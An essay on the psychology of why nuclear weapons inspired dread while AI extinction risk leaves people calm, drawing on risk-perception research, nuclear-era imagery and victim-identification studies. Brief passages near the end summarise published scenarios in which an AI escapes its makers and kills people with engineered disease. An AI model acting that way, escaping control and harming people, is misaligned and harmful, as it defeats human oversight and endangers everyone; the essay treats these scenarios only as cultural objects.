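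The affect heuristic probably explains some of the correlation of −0.64, but the content of the statements must explain part of it too. People don't need an overall feeling to judge that an AI that improves our health is useful and one that misuses our data is not. Each person also rated a different random selection of statements, so someone who got mostly grim ones would report high risk and low benefit even without any bias.

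Random selection does not explain why the link was so much weaker among the experts, because they rated the statements in the same way. Perhaps people who know a technology well can more easily think of it as both useful and dangerous. The experts may not be typical, though, since they were mostly Germans from the researchers' professional networks and people to whom those contacts forwarded the survey.

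The public also judged AI differently depending on its use. On average, people welcomed AI as a helper with their tasks (+17.6 for overall value) and as a conversation partner for elderly people (+18.1), but strongly disliked the idea of AI supervising their private lives (−50.6). If people had a single general feeling about AI, their ratings would not differ this much. Someone could like a chatbot and still fear a later system if they think of the two as different.

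The public gave the statement that AI destroys humanity a risk rating of +42, well below misuse by criminals (+68) and surveillance of private life (+67). This is the oddest of their answers, because the question was about personal risk and the destruction of humanity would presumably include the person answering. Many participants may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely.

Doubts about likelihood cannot explain the usefulness ratings, though. People rated an AI that destroys humanity at −29 for usefulness and one that creates valuable works of art at −38. Taken literally, they considered destroying humanity less useless than creating art, which nobody believes. Participants gave 75 ratings in a survey that typically took under ten minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating, so they can hardly have been imagining the deaths of everyone they knew when they rated the statement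 about destroying humanity.

### A weapon nobody kept at home

Ordinary people had no daily experience of the hydrogen bomb that might have made them like it. Its supporters believed that the threat of retaliation prevented war, but that benefit consisted of something not happening. Many people now find AI helpful for everyday tasks such as answering letters or helping a child with homework, and the systems they use are the forerunners of those that some scientists warn about.

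But people expected everyday benefits from atomic energy too. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments use atomic energy in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. The following year, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 Disney produced a television film called *Our Friend the Atom*. The American government even considered using nuclear explosions to dig a harbour in Alaska. An American in the late 1950s could easily have thought of the atom as both the worst danger and the greatest hope of the age, and many people now talk about AI in roughly the same way.

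These benefits were mostly promises. The first large American nuclear power station started up only at the end of 1957, and people using electricity from a reactor can't tell it from any other. People could also welcome the reactor and fear the bomb, because they were separate machines in separate places, whereas the same AI system can draft a letter and break into a computer.

People dreaded nuclear power for decades despite its usefulness. Participants in the 2013 study rated its benefits above those of most other items on the list and still gave it the highest dread rating. Perhaps people's fear of nuclear weapons extended to reactors, or perhaps a benefit that people do not notice does little to calm them.

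Liking AI in civilian life seems to affect how people judge it as a weapon. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses, from decision support to machines that kill without human control. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were substantially more likely to support its military use, and this belief predicted support better than their views on military force did. The researchers suspect that people who know little about military systems judge them by the AI they meet every day. Machines that kill without human control still had the least support in every country.

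The affect heuristic cannot easily explain another result from the same survey. People who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A technology's danger can be a reason to want your own side to have it, an argument familiar from the nuclear arms race.

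### The people who use it most

In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, people who used AI a lot worried less about it, as one would expect if usefulness makes AI seem safer. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported the finding, but its correspondent, David Brancaccio, said he could not tell from the data whether familiarity leads to trust or people who like technology are optimists to begin with.

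The second possibility, selection, is serious because people who distrust AI have a good reason not to use it. Light users would therefore be more worried than heavy users even if using AI had no effect on anyone's fears. Researchers cannot separate the two possibilities by surveying people once. They would have to follow the same people as they started using AI, or give it to a randomly chosen group and see whether its members became less worried.

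The fears that Chapman University asked about also differ from dread of extinction. AI fears reached its top ten for the first time, and they were about harm to the political process and the economy. A person who uses AI at work could easily become less worried that it will hurt the economy without changing their mind about the risk of losing control of it.

Most Americans do not expect AI to do them much good, which is a bigger difficulty for the view that its usefulness keeps the public calm. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent thought the opposite. The figures had hardly changed since March. The German public's average rating of AI's benefit was also slightly below neutral. Among people who feel this way, the affect heuristic should increase fear of AI, which may be one reason stated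 concern is so high.

People can expect a technology to do more harm than good and still use it every day, as many do with social media. They may have experienced AI's benefits themselves, such as finishing a letter early, but only read about its harms. But the idea that usefulness softens people's judgement of a hazard applies best to those who like using AI and have found it helpful. This group probably includes many who work with AI or follow it closely, and therefore some of those who say they believe in the danger but cannot feel it.

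## Pictures: Hiroshima, the mushroom cloud and the missing image of an AI catastrophe

Even someone who dislikes AI and gets no benefit from it may have trouble picturing an AI catastrophe. Almost anyone who thinks about nuclear war can picture a mushroom cloud, but someone who thinks about losing control of AI may picture a robot from a film, or nothing in particular. This difference is a common explanation of why the bomb was easier to dread. The psychology behind it is fairly good, but the history fits less well, because the mushroom cloud, the best-known picture of nuclear war, shows nobody being hurt.

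### From a scene to a likelihood

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works well enough, since common things are easy to remember. But people can also think of something easily because they have just imagined it, which doesn't make it any more common.

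Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people expect it, using 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were afterwards more likely to predict that he would, and the same was true for Gerald Ford. Other psychologists then found that people who had imagined winning a contest or being arrested thought that event more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

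All of these events are easy to imagine. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012), a chapter first published as an article in 1985, examined what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Students at Arizona State University were told about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused muscle aches, low energy and severe headaches, which most of them had probably had before. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. In each group, some students only read the description, while others also imagined having the illness for three weeks. All of the students rated how likely they were to catch it.

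Students who imagined the illness thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it when the symptoms were familiar, but less likely when the symptoms were vague. Trying to picture the illness with vague symptoms must have lowered the estimate, presumably because it was difficult. An inflamed liver may well sound rare to a healthy twenty-year-old, but it would have sounded just as rare to the students who only read about it.

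Asking people to imagine losing control of AI could backfire in the same way. A machine whose goals diverge slightly from ours is hard to picture, more like an inflamed liver than a headache. Someone who tries to picture it and fails may take that as a sign that it won't happen. The experiment is only suggestive, though, because the students knew nothing about the illness except what they had just read, whereas most people have heard a good deal about AI.

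These experiments measured judgements of likelihood, and someone can think an event likely without worrying much about it. In 2005 Emily Holmes and Andrew Mathews tested whether imagining also affects feeling. They played people descriptions of unpleasant events and asked some to imagine each event and others to concentrate on the meaning of the words. The people who imagined the events became more anxious. If this also holds for larger dangers, a person who has followed an argument about AI but has no scene to picture could agree with every step and stay calm.

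### What people saw when they thought of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, Fiske, Felicia Pratto and Mark Pavelchak surveyed people in Pittsburgh by telephone and asked what they imagined about nuclear war. The answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete. One typical answer was "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." A more concrete one began "Death. Buildings on fire. Screaming." If pictures were the source of nuclear dread, people should have described more vivid ones.

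People surveyed in Pittsburgh described material ruin, such as dust, barren land and the absence of cities, more than human suffering. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, spoke almost entirely about what had happened to people. A 1954 survey had found much the same images as the Pittsburgh one, so nearly thirty years of films, novels and civil defence leaflets had not noticeably shifted the focus towards human suffering.

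People may have answered in general phrases partly because they were interviewed by telephone, and a general phrase is the easiest thing to say to a stranger who asks about nuclear war. Some therapists known for peace activism heard much more vivid descriptions from their patients. But people who choose such therapists are not typical, and Fiske trusted the surveys more.

Antinuclear activists did have vivid images of dismembered bodies and miles of rubble, and they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day. Fiske thought that having the subject constantly on their minds had probably made the images detailed, more than the images had made them activists. Most other people expected a nuclear war to kill them but had only a rough idea of how.

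### A cloud with nobody in it

Many Americans first saw the mushroom cloud in Life magazine's issue of 20 August 1945, which printed full-page photographs of the explosions over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The photographers were in aeroplanes miles away, and their pictures show none of the tens of thousands of people who were dead or dying under the smoke.

At first the mushroom cloud didn't necessarily stand for anything terrible. A November 1946 photograph in Lenscratch's *Atomic Reactions* (2023) shows Vice Admiral William Blandy, who had commanded that summer's atomic tests in the Pacific, and his wife cutting a cake shaped like a mushroom cloud. Clark County in Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, put a mushroom cloud on its official seal, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future*, an essay on photographs of the nuclear age, describes the first images of atomic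 warfare as morally ambivalent and rather abstract. An artist who wanted the cloud to mean death had to make that explicit. Soon after the war Robert Osborn, who had drawn cartoons for US Navy safety brochures, gave it the face of a smirking skull.

Photographers and film crews recorded burned and dying people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the American government tightly controlled which images it released, as Curationist's *Art of the Atomic Bomb* describes. Americans could read about survivors in John Hersey's *Hiroshima* from 1946, years before most of them saw a picture of one. In September 1952, after the occupation of Japan had ended, *Life* printed a set of Japanese photographs of the victims. A Japanese crew had also shot film in the ruins, which the American government kept for about twenty years. A short American documentary used it in 1970.

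In *Un-Stereotyping Nuclear Weapons?*, Arnold and Krenčeyová (2024) trace the way news outlets illustrate nuclear stories today back to this censorship. The pictures still show mushroom clouds and missile tests, and hardly any people apart from a few heads of state. The report is a guide for journalists that argues against nuclear weapons, but anyone can check its description of the pictures by searching for stock photographs.

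When the bomb was new, the picture Americans knew best was of the mushroom cloud, seen from a safe distance. It conveyed scale well, since one bomb from one aeroplane had produced a cloud taller than Mount Everest. The shape was simple enough for a child to draw, and an editor could evoke the subject with a picture the size of a postage stamp. Because it was a photograph, nobody could say the bomb was imaginary.

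Viewers had to know what the mushroom cloud was to see an atrocity in it. Hariman and Lucaites's *The Iconic Image of the Mushroom Cloud* (2011) nonetheless appeared in a book about photographs of atrocity. In a 1991 essay on the same image, Peggy Rosenthal traced the very different meanings people had attached to it. By then the cloud had long been an emblem of nuclear anxiety, along with the Doomsday Clock and the drills in which schoolchildren hid under their desks.

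Boyd, in a chapter on the less tangible effects of nuclear weapons, argues that cloud photographs, films and books gave people a nearly universal idea of what a nuclear war would be like. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the pictures frightened them. A shared image makes a danger easy to recall and mention, so it should raise salience. But a photograph of a cloud over an unseen city may cause little dread unless the viewer thinks about the people underneath.

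### What people didn't know about the bomb

Arnold and Krenčeyová also complain that the cloud makes the explosion look like the end of the disaster, when for survivors it is the beginning. An experiment from 2018 suggests that many Americans had this misconception. In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, Koch and Wells (2019) asked people to imagine that a hostile country was trying to build nuclear weapons. Participants could destroy its facility with conventional bombs or a nuclear strike.

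Twenty-two percent of those who got no further information chose the nuclear strike. Many thought it was more likely to succeed. One preferred it to a cruise missile attack, believing that people would not suffer and linger on. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the building of the bomb, encouraged that belief in 1945 when he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die.

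Other participants first read what each kind of weapon would do to civilians, including the burns and radiation injuries from a nuclear weapon. Only 14 percent of them chose the nuclear strike. Koch and Wells also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered one anyway. Sixty-seven percent of the uninformed participants said they would, compared with only 35 percent of those who had read about the harm.

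The War Prevention Initiative (2022), a group that opposes nuclear weapons, summarised Koch and Wells's full 2021 study. Both experiments used a representative sample of Americans. People who read about human injuries felt more sympathy for the victims and were less inclined to blame them for their government's actions. But part of the effect seemed to come from self-interest, because the descriptions also made people think about a nuclear attack on their own country. In the second experiment, an explicit risk of retaliation also reduced support for a strike.

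These participants were reading, so a scene doesn't have to come from a photograph. They were adults in a country that had lived with images of nuclear war for over seventy years, yet a few paragraphs about burns changed many of their minds. They hadn't learned from pictures of the mushroom cloud what those paragraphs told them.

Support for using a weapon isn't the same as dread of it, however. Koch and Wells asked about a strike on foreigners, which the participants or their president could decide against. And thinking about casualties doesn't always turn people against the bomb. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American troop deaths rose. The effect may depend on whether people picture dying soldiers or burned civilians.

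### One hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film that showed Americans what pictures of the mushroom cloud leave out. It follows people in and around Kansas City through a nuclear attack and the weeks of sickness and disorder after it. About 100 million people watched, a record for a television film (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Brandon Stoddard, the executive who had the idea, wanted to show the lives of ordinary Americans after a war rather than the president's bunker.

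Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and defenders of American nuclear policy feared it would. Overpeck points out that both sides assumed viewers would absorb the images and then act on them.

Social scientists had weeks of warning, so they could interview people before and after the broadcast. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) used a national telephone survey. Two other studies came out the same year, *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) and *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984). *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), which used a survey of households, followed five years later.

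| Study | Whom they asked, and when | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 510 people before the broadcast and 418 after it, on the same evening | More people declined to say whether Ronald Reagan or Walter Mondale was likelier to preside over a nuclear war (47%, then 58%) | Views on a freeze and on how likely or severe a war would be |
| Nelson and Slem | 370 students, eight days before and ten days after | Viewers became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects | Attitudes to arms control |
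| Miller and Quarles | 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before and 232 after | Viewers were more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern | The importance of nuclear war compared with four other issues, such as crime and inflation |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households, two weeks before and again after | Nuclear war was more on people's minds; they felt worse about it, and fewer expected or wanted to survive one | Many changes were not confined to people who had watched |

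The film affected how people felt but barely changed their opinions about policy. Fiske found the same pattern in the other studies she reviewed. She also found that the emotional effect wore off. People thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks and then went back to normal, and the extra worry lasted at least a couple of weeks.

The pictures may explain only part of the film's effects. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of them across their entire sample, including people who had not watched, which suggests that the weeks of controversy caused some of the effects. Nelson and Slem found greater anxiety only among viewers, but their students had chosen whether to watch, and those who did may have been more inclined to be upset by the film. To separate the film's effects from those of the controversy, researchers would have had to decide who saw the film, which was hardly possible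 with 100 million people watching at home.

An earlier study did not have the publicity problem. In 1970 researchers measured the effect of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, the short documentary that used the withheld Japanese footage and showed real injured people. Afterwards viewers reported more anxiety and less desire to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change, just as in 1983.

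In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) reviewed polls from the period and found that the expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. It was already falling when *The Day After* appeared at the end of 1983, and the film did not reverse the trend. This suggests that such pictures did not drive fear of nuclear war in the country as a whole. It also agrees with Mueller's finding that people's expectations of war in the 1950s followed the conduct of governments.

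President Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that it contributed to what historians call Reagan's reversal, his turn towards a less confrontational policy, and so made the world safer for a time. The diary entry is good evidence that pictures can produce dread, even in a man who must have had many briefings on nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence about their effect on policy. In the longer extract that Mental Floss quotes, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A supporter of the freeze could have watched the same scenes and concluded that there should be fewer missiles.

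The public's reaction was similarly unexpected. In a later article, *Before and after the day after*, Adams's team (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) interpreted the shift in Reagan's favour as people rallying round their leader. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons.

### What an AI catastrophe looks like

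There is no photograph of an AI catastrophe, so picture editors use whatever looks like AI, usually a white humanoid robot or a glowing blue brain. In 2021, researchers and non-profit groups started Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternatives, because they think such pictures mislead people about what the technology is.

Many people think of robots when they think of AI. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for a paper published in 2019. When asked what AI was, 42 percent gave a plausible definition and 25 percent thought it meant robots. The researchers then described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four bleak. People felt more excitement than worry about only two of them, in which AI makes life easier or longer.

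Cave and Dihal drew the eight stories from their analysis of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In the bleak ones, people lose their humanity, become obsolete, prefer machines to each other, or face a machine revolt. So by the time ChatGPT appeared, the public already knew many AI scenes and found most of them worrying. But people stated this concern about stories that the researchers had just described to them.

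The best-known revolt is in *The Terminator*, which came out in October 1984, less than a year after *The Day After*. In it, a military computer system called Skynet attacks the human race by starting a nuclear war. The most harrowing scene in the series, a nightmare in the 1991 sequel, shows a nuclear blast over Los Angeles burning parents and children in a playground. The film that many people think of first when they hear about dangerous AI therefore took its image of catastrophe from the bomb, and its only other major image of the threat is a metal skeleton with red eyes.

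Data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, are easy to photograph and have attracted the kind of local protest that missile bases once did. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly objected to the effects on electricity bills, water, noise and land, which are sensible concerns but have little to do with human extinction. Protesters can gather at a data centre, but a picture of one shows a windowless building that looks like the warehouses many people already live near.

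### Writing the missing scene

Scientists have faced this difficulty before. Until 1983 nobody had pictured a nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and crops would freeze. The idea came from calculations that the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had begun after a dust storm on Mars. Powell reports that in their baseline case, sunlight would fall to a few percent of normal and the temperature to −25°C.

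Sagan wanted the public to see nuclear winter, and his team hired a public relations firm that recruited artists to paint it. On 30 October 1983, three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the Sunday supplement Parade ran his article with pictures of the Earth disappearing under cloud. Sagan warned readers that what followed was horrifying and said that it horrified him. In the polls that Powell examined, respondents still did not think nuclear war was any more imminent afterwards.

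Two works from 2025 tried to do something similar for AI. *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario that runs almost month by month from mid-2025. It follows an invented company and its numbered AI agents, includes a theft by Chinese spies, and offers a choice of two endings. In the worse one, the machines release biological weapons in 2030 and most people are dead within hours. This scenario also reached the White House. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

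*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mostly argument, but its middle section tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from its makers and spreads a disease. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this particular sequence of events. They included the story because readers find it hard to take an outcome seriously when they can't see how it could come about.

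Both works give readers people, places and dates to think about, which, according to Sherman's result, should make the danger seem more likely. But they are less successful as pictures. Much of *AI 2027* happens in meetings and in computer code, and it describes the deaths in only a few sentences. That may be quite realistic, but it doesn't give readers an image like the burning playground.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters about a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the probability of a suspension, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. The second group gave the higher figure, although the two events together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. A story about how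 something could happen makes it easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for probability. Readers may feel more afraid after *AI 2027*, but every additional detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. They may still have been too calm before reading it, if they had treated an outcome they could not picture as impossible.

No study seems to have measured people's feelings before and after they read one of these scenarios or watched a film about AI, as researchers did with *The Day After*. The closest evidence comes from three online experiments on headlines, with 10,800 people in all, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic ones became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms such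 as bias and misinformation. In every group, though, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. A headline can evidently raise stated concern without a picture, but these experiments could not show whether it produces dread.

### Whether a wrong picture is better than none

The robot might still be useful as a sign of AI's dangers, much as the mushroom cloud was for the bomb. The cloud was also misleading, since it hid the victims and made death look quick, but it kept the danger easy to recall. A reader who sees a red-eyed robot skull above an article knows at once what the article is about.

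But the robot comes from entertainment, whereas photographs of the mushroom cloud recorded something that had happened. A film about climate change shows how much that difference could matter. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a sudden ice age engulfs New York within days, which climate scientists do not expect. In a study published in 2006, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema audiences before and after they saw the film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change, but they also thought extreme events were less likely to result from it and had trouble telling the science from the fiction.

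If films about AI work the same way, they would raise people's stated concern and lower their estimate of the danger. Harris complained of roughly this response when he said that people find death by science fiction fun. This effect would also help explain why so many Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival but vote based on grocery prices.

A false picture can also lead people to look for the wrong signs of danger. Someone who expects the danger to arrive as a robot army can see that there isn't one and relax. The mushroom cloud didn't mislead people in this way. Those who imagined nuclear war as a cloud over a city had an accurate picture of the weapon, though not of the suffering.

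For most people, the robot image is probably slightly better than nothing, since it at least keeps the subject in mind. It helps least the people who have read the most. They know that the argument doesn't depend on robots or malice, so they discard the one image everybody else has. They are left with a chain of reasoning and perhaps a scenario whose writers have told them not to take the details literally. Fiske's activists could fill in their sketch of nuclear war with burned bodies and rubble, because these had already existed in two cities, but someone who thinks about AI for several minutes a day has no comparable images to use.

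## Victims with names and victims who do not yet exist

From 1946, Americans could get to know some Hiroshima survivors by name. A photograph of the mushroom cloud showed how large the explosion was, but readers who followed one family through the morning of the bombing learned what it was like to be underneath it.

### Six people in Hiroshima

The New Yorker devoted its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to one article, "Hiroshima", by the American war reporter John Hersey. He had interviewed survivors in the city that spring, and he told the stories of six of them: two doctors, a Methodist pastor, a German priest, a clerk at a tin works, and a tailor's widow with three young children. The widow, Hatsuyo Nakamura, dug her children out of their collapsed house. She earned her living with a sewing machine, and before they fled the fires she sank it in a tank of water to protect it.

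The New Yorker issue containing John Hersey's "Hiroshima" sold out. A radio network broadcast the whole text over four evenings, and the Book-of-the-Month Club sent its members free copies when it came out as a book. The government was still withholding most photographs of the injured, so for many readers the six survivors Hersey wrote about were the first victims they knew anything about. He described people with jobs and small worries, in a country that Americans had hated a year before, and didn't argue about whether the bombing had been right.

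Many readers wrote to the magazine to say the article had moved them. But in the 1970s, the historian Michael Yavenditti studied its reception and found little sign that it had turned Americans against the decision to drop the bomb. Researchers similarly found that *The Day After* upset viewers without changing their views on policy.

A mother in Ohio could grieve for Mrs Nakamura without feeling dread for her own children. To become afraid, she only had to consider that another country might one day have the same bomb.

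### Twenty-five women and twenty-three fishermen

The pastor in Hersey's article, Kiyoshi Tanimoto, later worked with the magazine editor Norman Cousins to bring 25 young women from Hiroshima to New York. Most had been schoolgirls when the bomb scarred them. They arrived in May 1955. Surgeons at Mount Sinai Hospital operated on them without charge, and the women stayed with American families between operations. That month Tanimoto appeared on the television programme *This Is Your Life* with two of the women, whom viewers saw only as silhouettes behind a screen. The audience sent tens of thousands of dollars.

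The visit probably evoked more sympathy than fear. American doctors were repairing some of the damage an American bomb had done, and viewers could send a cheque and feel a little better.

What happened to the crew of a Japanese tuna boat in 1954 frightened people. On 1 March the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with more than twice the expected force. The boat, the Lucky Dragon, was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. White ash fell on the 23 men aboard for hours, and all of them developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, aged 40. American officials blamed hepatitis, but few people in Japan accepted that explanation.

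Nobody had attacked these men, and their country was at peace. Some of their catch had gone to market before anyone tested it, so anyone in Japan who ate tuna could imagine being next. By the following summer, more than 30 million people there, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Some of this was anger at the United States, whose occupation of Japan had ended only two years before the test. But fallout had also already reached Japan's fish markets, whereas Hersey's readers had to imagine the bomb reaching them.

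The same fallout landed on more than 200 people in the Marshall Islands, and many of them became ill. Hardly anyone outside the islands learned their names, and they affected world opinion far less than the 23 fishermen did. Perhaps people elsewhere would have cared more if they had known who the islanders were. But Japan also had national newspapers and a government that could complain to Washington, so the comparison can't show whether knowing the victims' names made the difference.

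### Testing what a name adds

People tend to respond more strongly to one known person than to a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture and short description of a little girl. Half of the participants had first read a brief lesson about the effect.

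| Average donation, out of $5 | Facts about hunger | One girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. They gave no more to the people in the statistics. Analysis may be able to weaken a feeling but not create one, which would explain why someone can reason carefully about AI risk and still feel nothing.

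This explanation needs stronger experimental support. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley, found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped, which explains 0.25 percent of the variation in helping. Donations in the Pennsylvania experiment typically differed from the average by about two dollars, so an effect of this size would have raised them by roughly 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 difference the experiment found. The meta-analysis found the effect reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as a request for money for a single photographed child who is poor and bears little responsibility for it.

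Maximilian Maier and colleagues then repeated the Pennsylvania experiment, registering their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the result as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 percent of the variation, and the data were compatible with anything up to 0.3 percent. Lee and Feeley's average falls inside that range, so the two results don't conflict. The effect may be very small or nonexistent.

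*The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, either in how much people helped or in which policies they supported. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a review of research on giving found that the single-victim effect had also failed to appear in field experiments.

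### Feeling without giving

Most of these studies measured donations rather than feelings such as dread. The case for an effect on feelings is somewhat better. *Compassion Fade* (2014) describes an experiment in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. People tended to report more distress and compassion about the one child. This may be because we see a single person as a coherent whole and form a stronger impression of them than of a group.

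In the Pennsylvania experiment, however, people who read about the girl gave more than people who read the statistics, but did not report significantly stronger feelings. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes three studies in which people reported stronger emotion when they saw a picture of a particular child or read about one, but those asked for money were no more willing to give it. If the newer studies are right, a known victim can make people feel more without much changing what they do, which is roughly what happened to Hersey's readers.

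Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, pointed out that identifying a victim usually means giving information about them, and people may respond to the information. To separate the two, they tested identification with no information at all. In one experiment, people could give money to others who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if the number had already been drawn at random than if it was about to be. In another, people gave more towards building a house for a needy family when a letter said that the charity had selected the family than when it said the charity would select one, although neither letter said which family.

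Hersey, by contrast, supplied about 30,000 words of information. No replication has tested anything like that, and failing to find an effect from one photograph and a paragraph is weak evidence about the effect of a book. The bomb therefore probably differs from AI less in having victims with names than in having survivors who could tell people about being bombed.

### Forty thousand times as many deaths

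Even a reader who knows six survivors well can't feel 200,000 deaths as 200,000 times as bad as one. This failure of feeling to grow in proportion to the number of deaths is called insensitivity to numbers. Nobody knows exactly how feeling grows with the number of deaths, but suppose, for illustration, that it grew with the square root. The upper estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki is about 200,000 deaths. The death of all 8 billion people alive would be 40,000 times as many, but it would feel only 200 times as bad, because 200 is the square root of 40,000.

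A curve that flattens can explain why people feel too little about extinction, but not why they would feel less about it than about the loss of two cities, because the curve is still rising. It also applies equally to a large nuclear war, which could also kill billions. People would feel less about a larger number of deaths only if the curve turned downwards, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* notes that concern does sometimes fall as the number of victims rises.

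That article also has the best recent evidence on how people weigh deaths from nuclear weapons. In autumn 2024 its researchers asked 2,957 American adults to read a mock news story about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win on the ground. Participants could choose to continue the ground war or to end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The researchers varied how many civilians the bomb would kill, either 100,000 or 2 million, and how many American troops would die without it.

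| Share who chose the nuclear strike | Bomb kills 100,000 | Bomb kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Story did not mention troop deaths | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 troops would die | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| All versions of the story | 31.6% | 27.6% |

Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty deterred only about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have chosen the bomb. When the story did not mention troop deaths, the increase deterred nobody. The researchers call this psychic numbing, but they use the term differently from Lifton, to mean that each additional death affects people less.

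The result is a little less damning than it looks. About 70 percent of respondents rejected the bomb whether it would kill 100,000 people or 2 million, many because they thought that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons or kill civilians. Someone who already refuses at the lower number can't refuse more strongly at the higher one, so respondents' feelings may have differed a good deal without affecting their answers.

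The researchers then let everyone choose among the two bombs and the ground war. Of those who had first seen only the larger bomb, 27.6 percent had chosen it. Now 40 percent chose a bomb, mostly the smaller one. People could compare the two numbers and see that 100,000 was far fewer, and some took this as a reason to accept it, including one participant who wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

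### The people who would die

Human extinction would leave no witnesses, and a large nuclear war might leave few. But survivors of Hiroshima could describe what one bomb was like, and John Hersey told the stories of six of them in 1946. No AI takeover has happened, even on a small scale, so there are no survivors to interview.

If AI killed everyone within the next twenty years, most of the victims would be people alive today. Any reader could name dozens of them, starting with their own children, so in one way it is odd that people often call the victims of extinction statistical. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and nobody alive can know them, but the danger to living people ought to be frightening enough on its own.

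Research on proportions makes the calm about extinction look even stranger. Small and colleagues explain that people respond more to the share of a group that dies than to the number. Ten deaths cause great concern in a village of 200 but little in a country of many millions. A single identified victim may seem so important partly because that person is 100 percent of the group. Extinction also kills 100 percent, so nothing could move people more if proportion were all that mattered.

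Dread about AI may be harder to feel because the event itself is uncertain. In the house-building experiment, it was enough for people to know that a particular family existed, without knowing who it was. Mrs Nakamura's house had already fallen down when Americans read about it, whereas someone who thinks about AI knows exactly who would die but not whether anything will happen.

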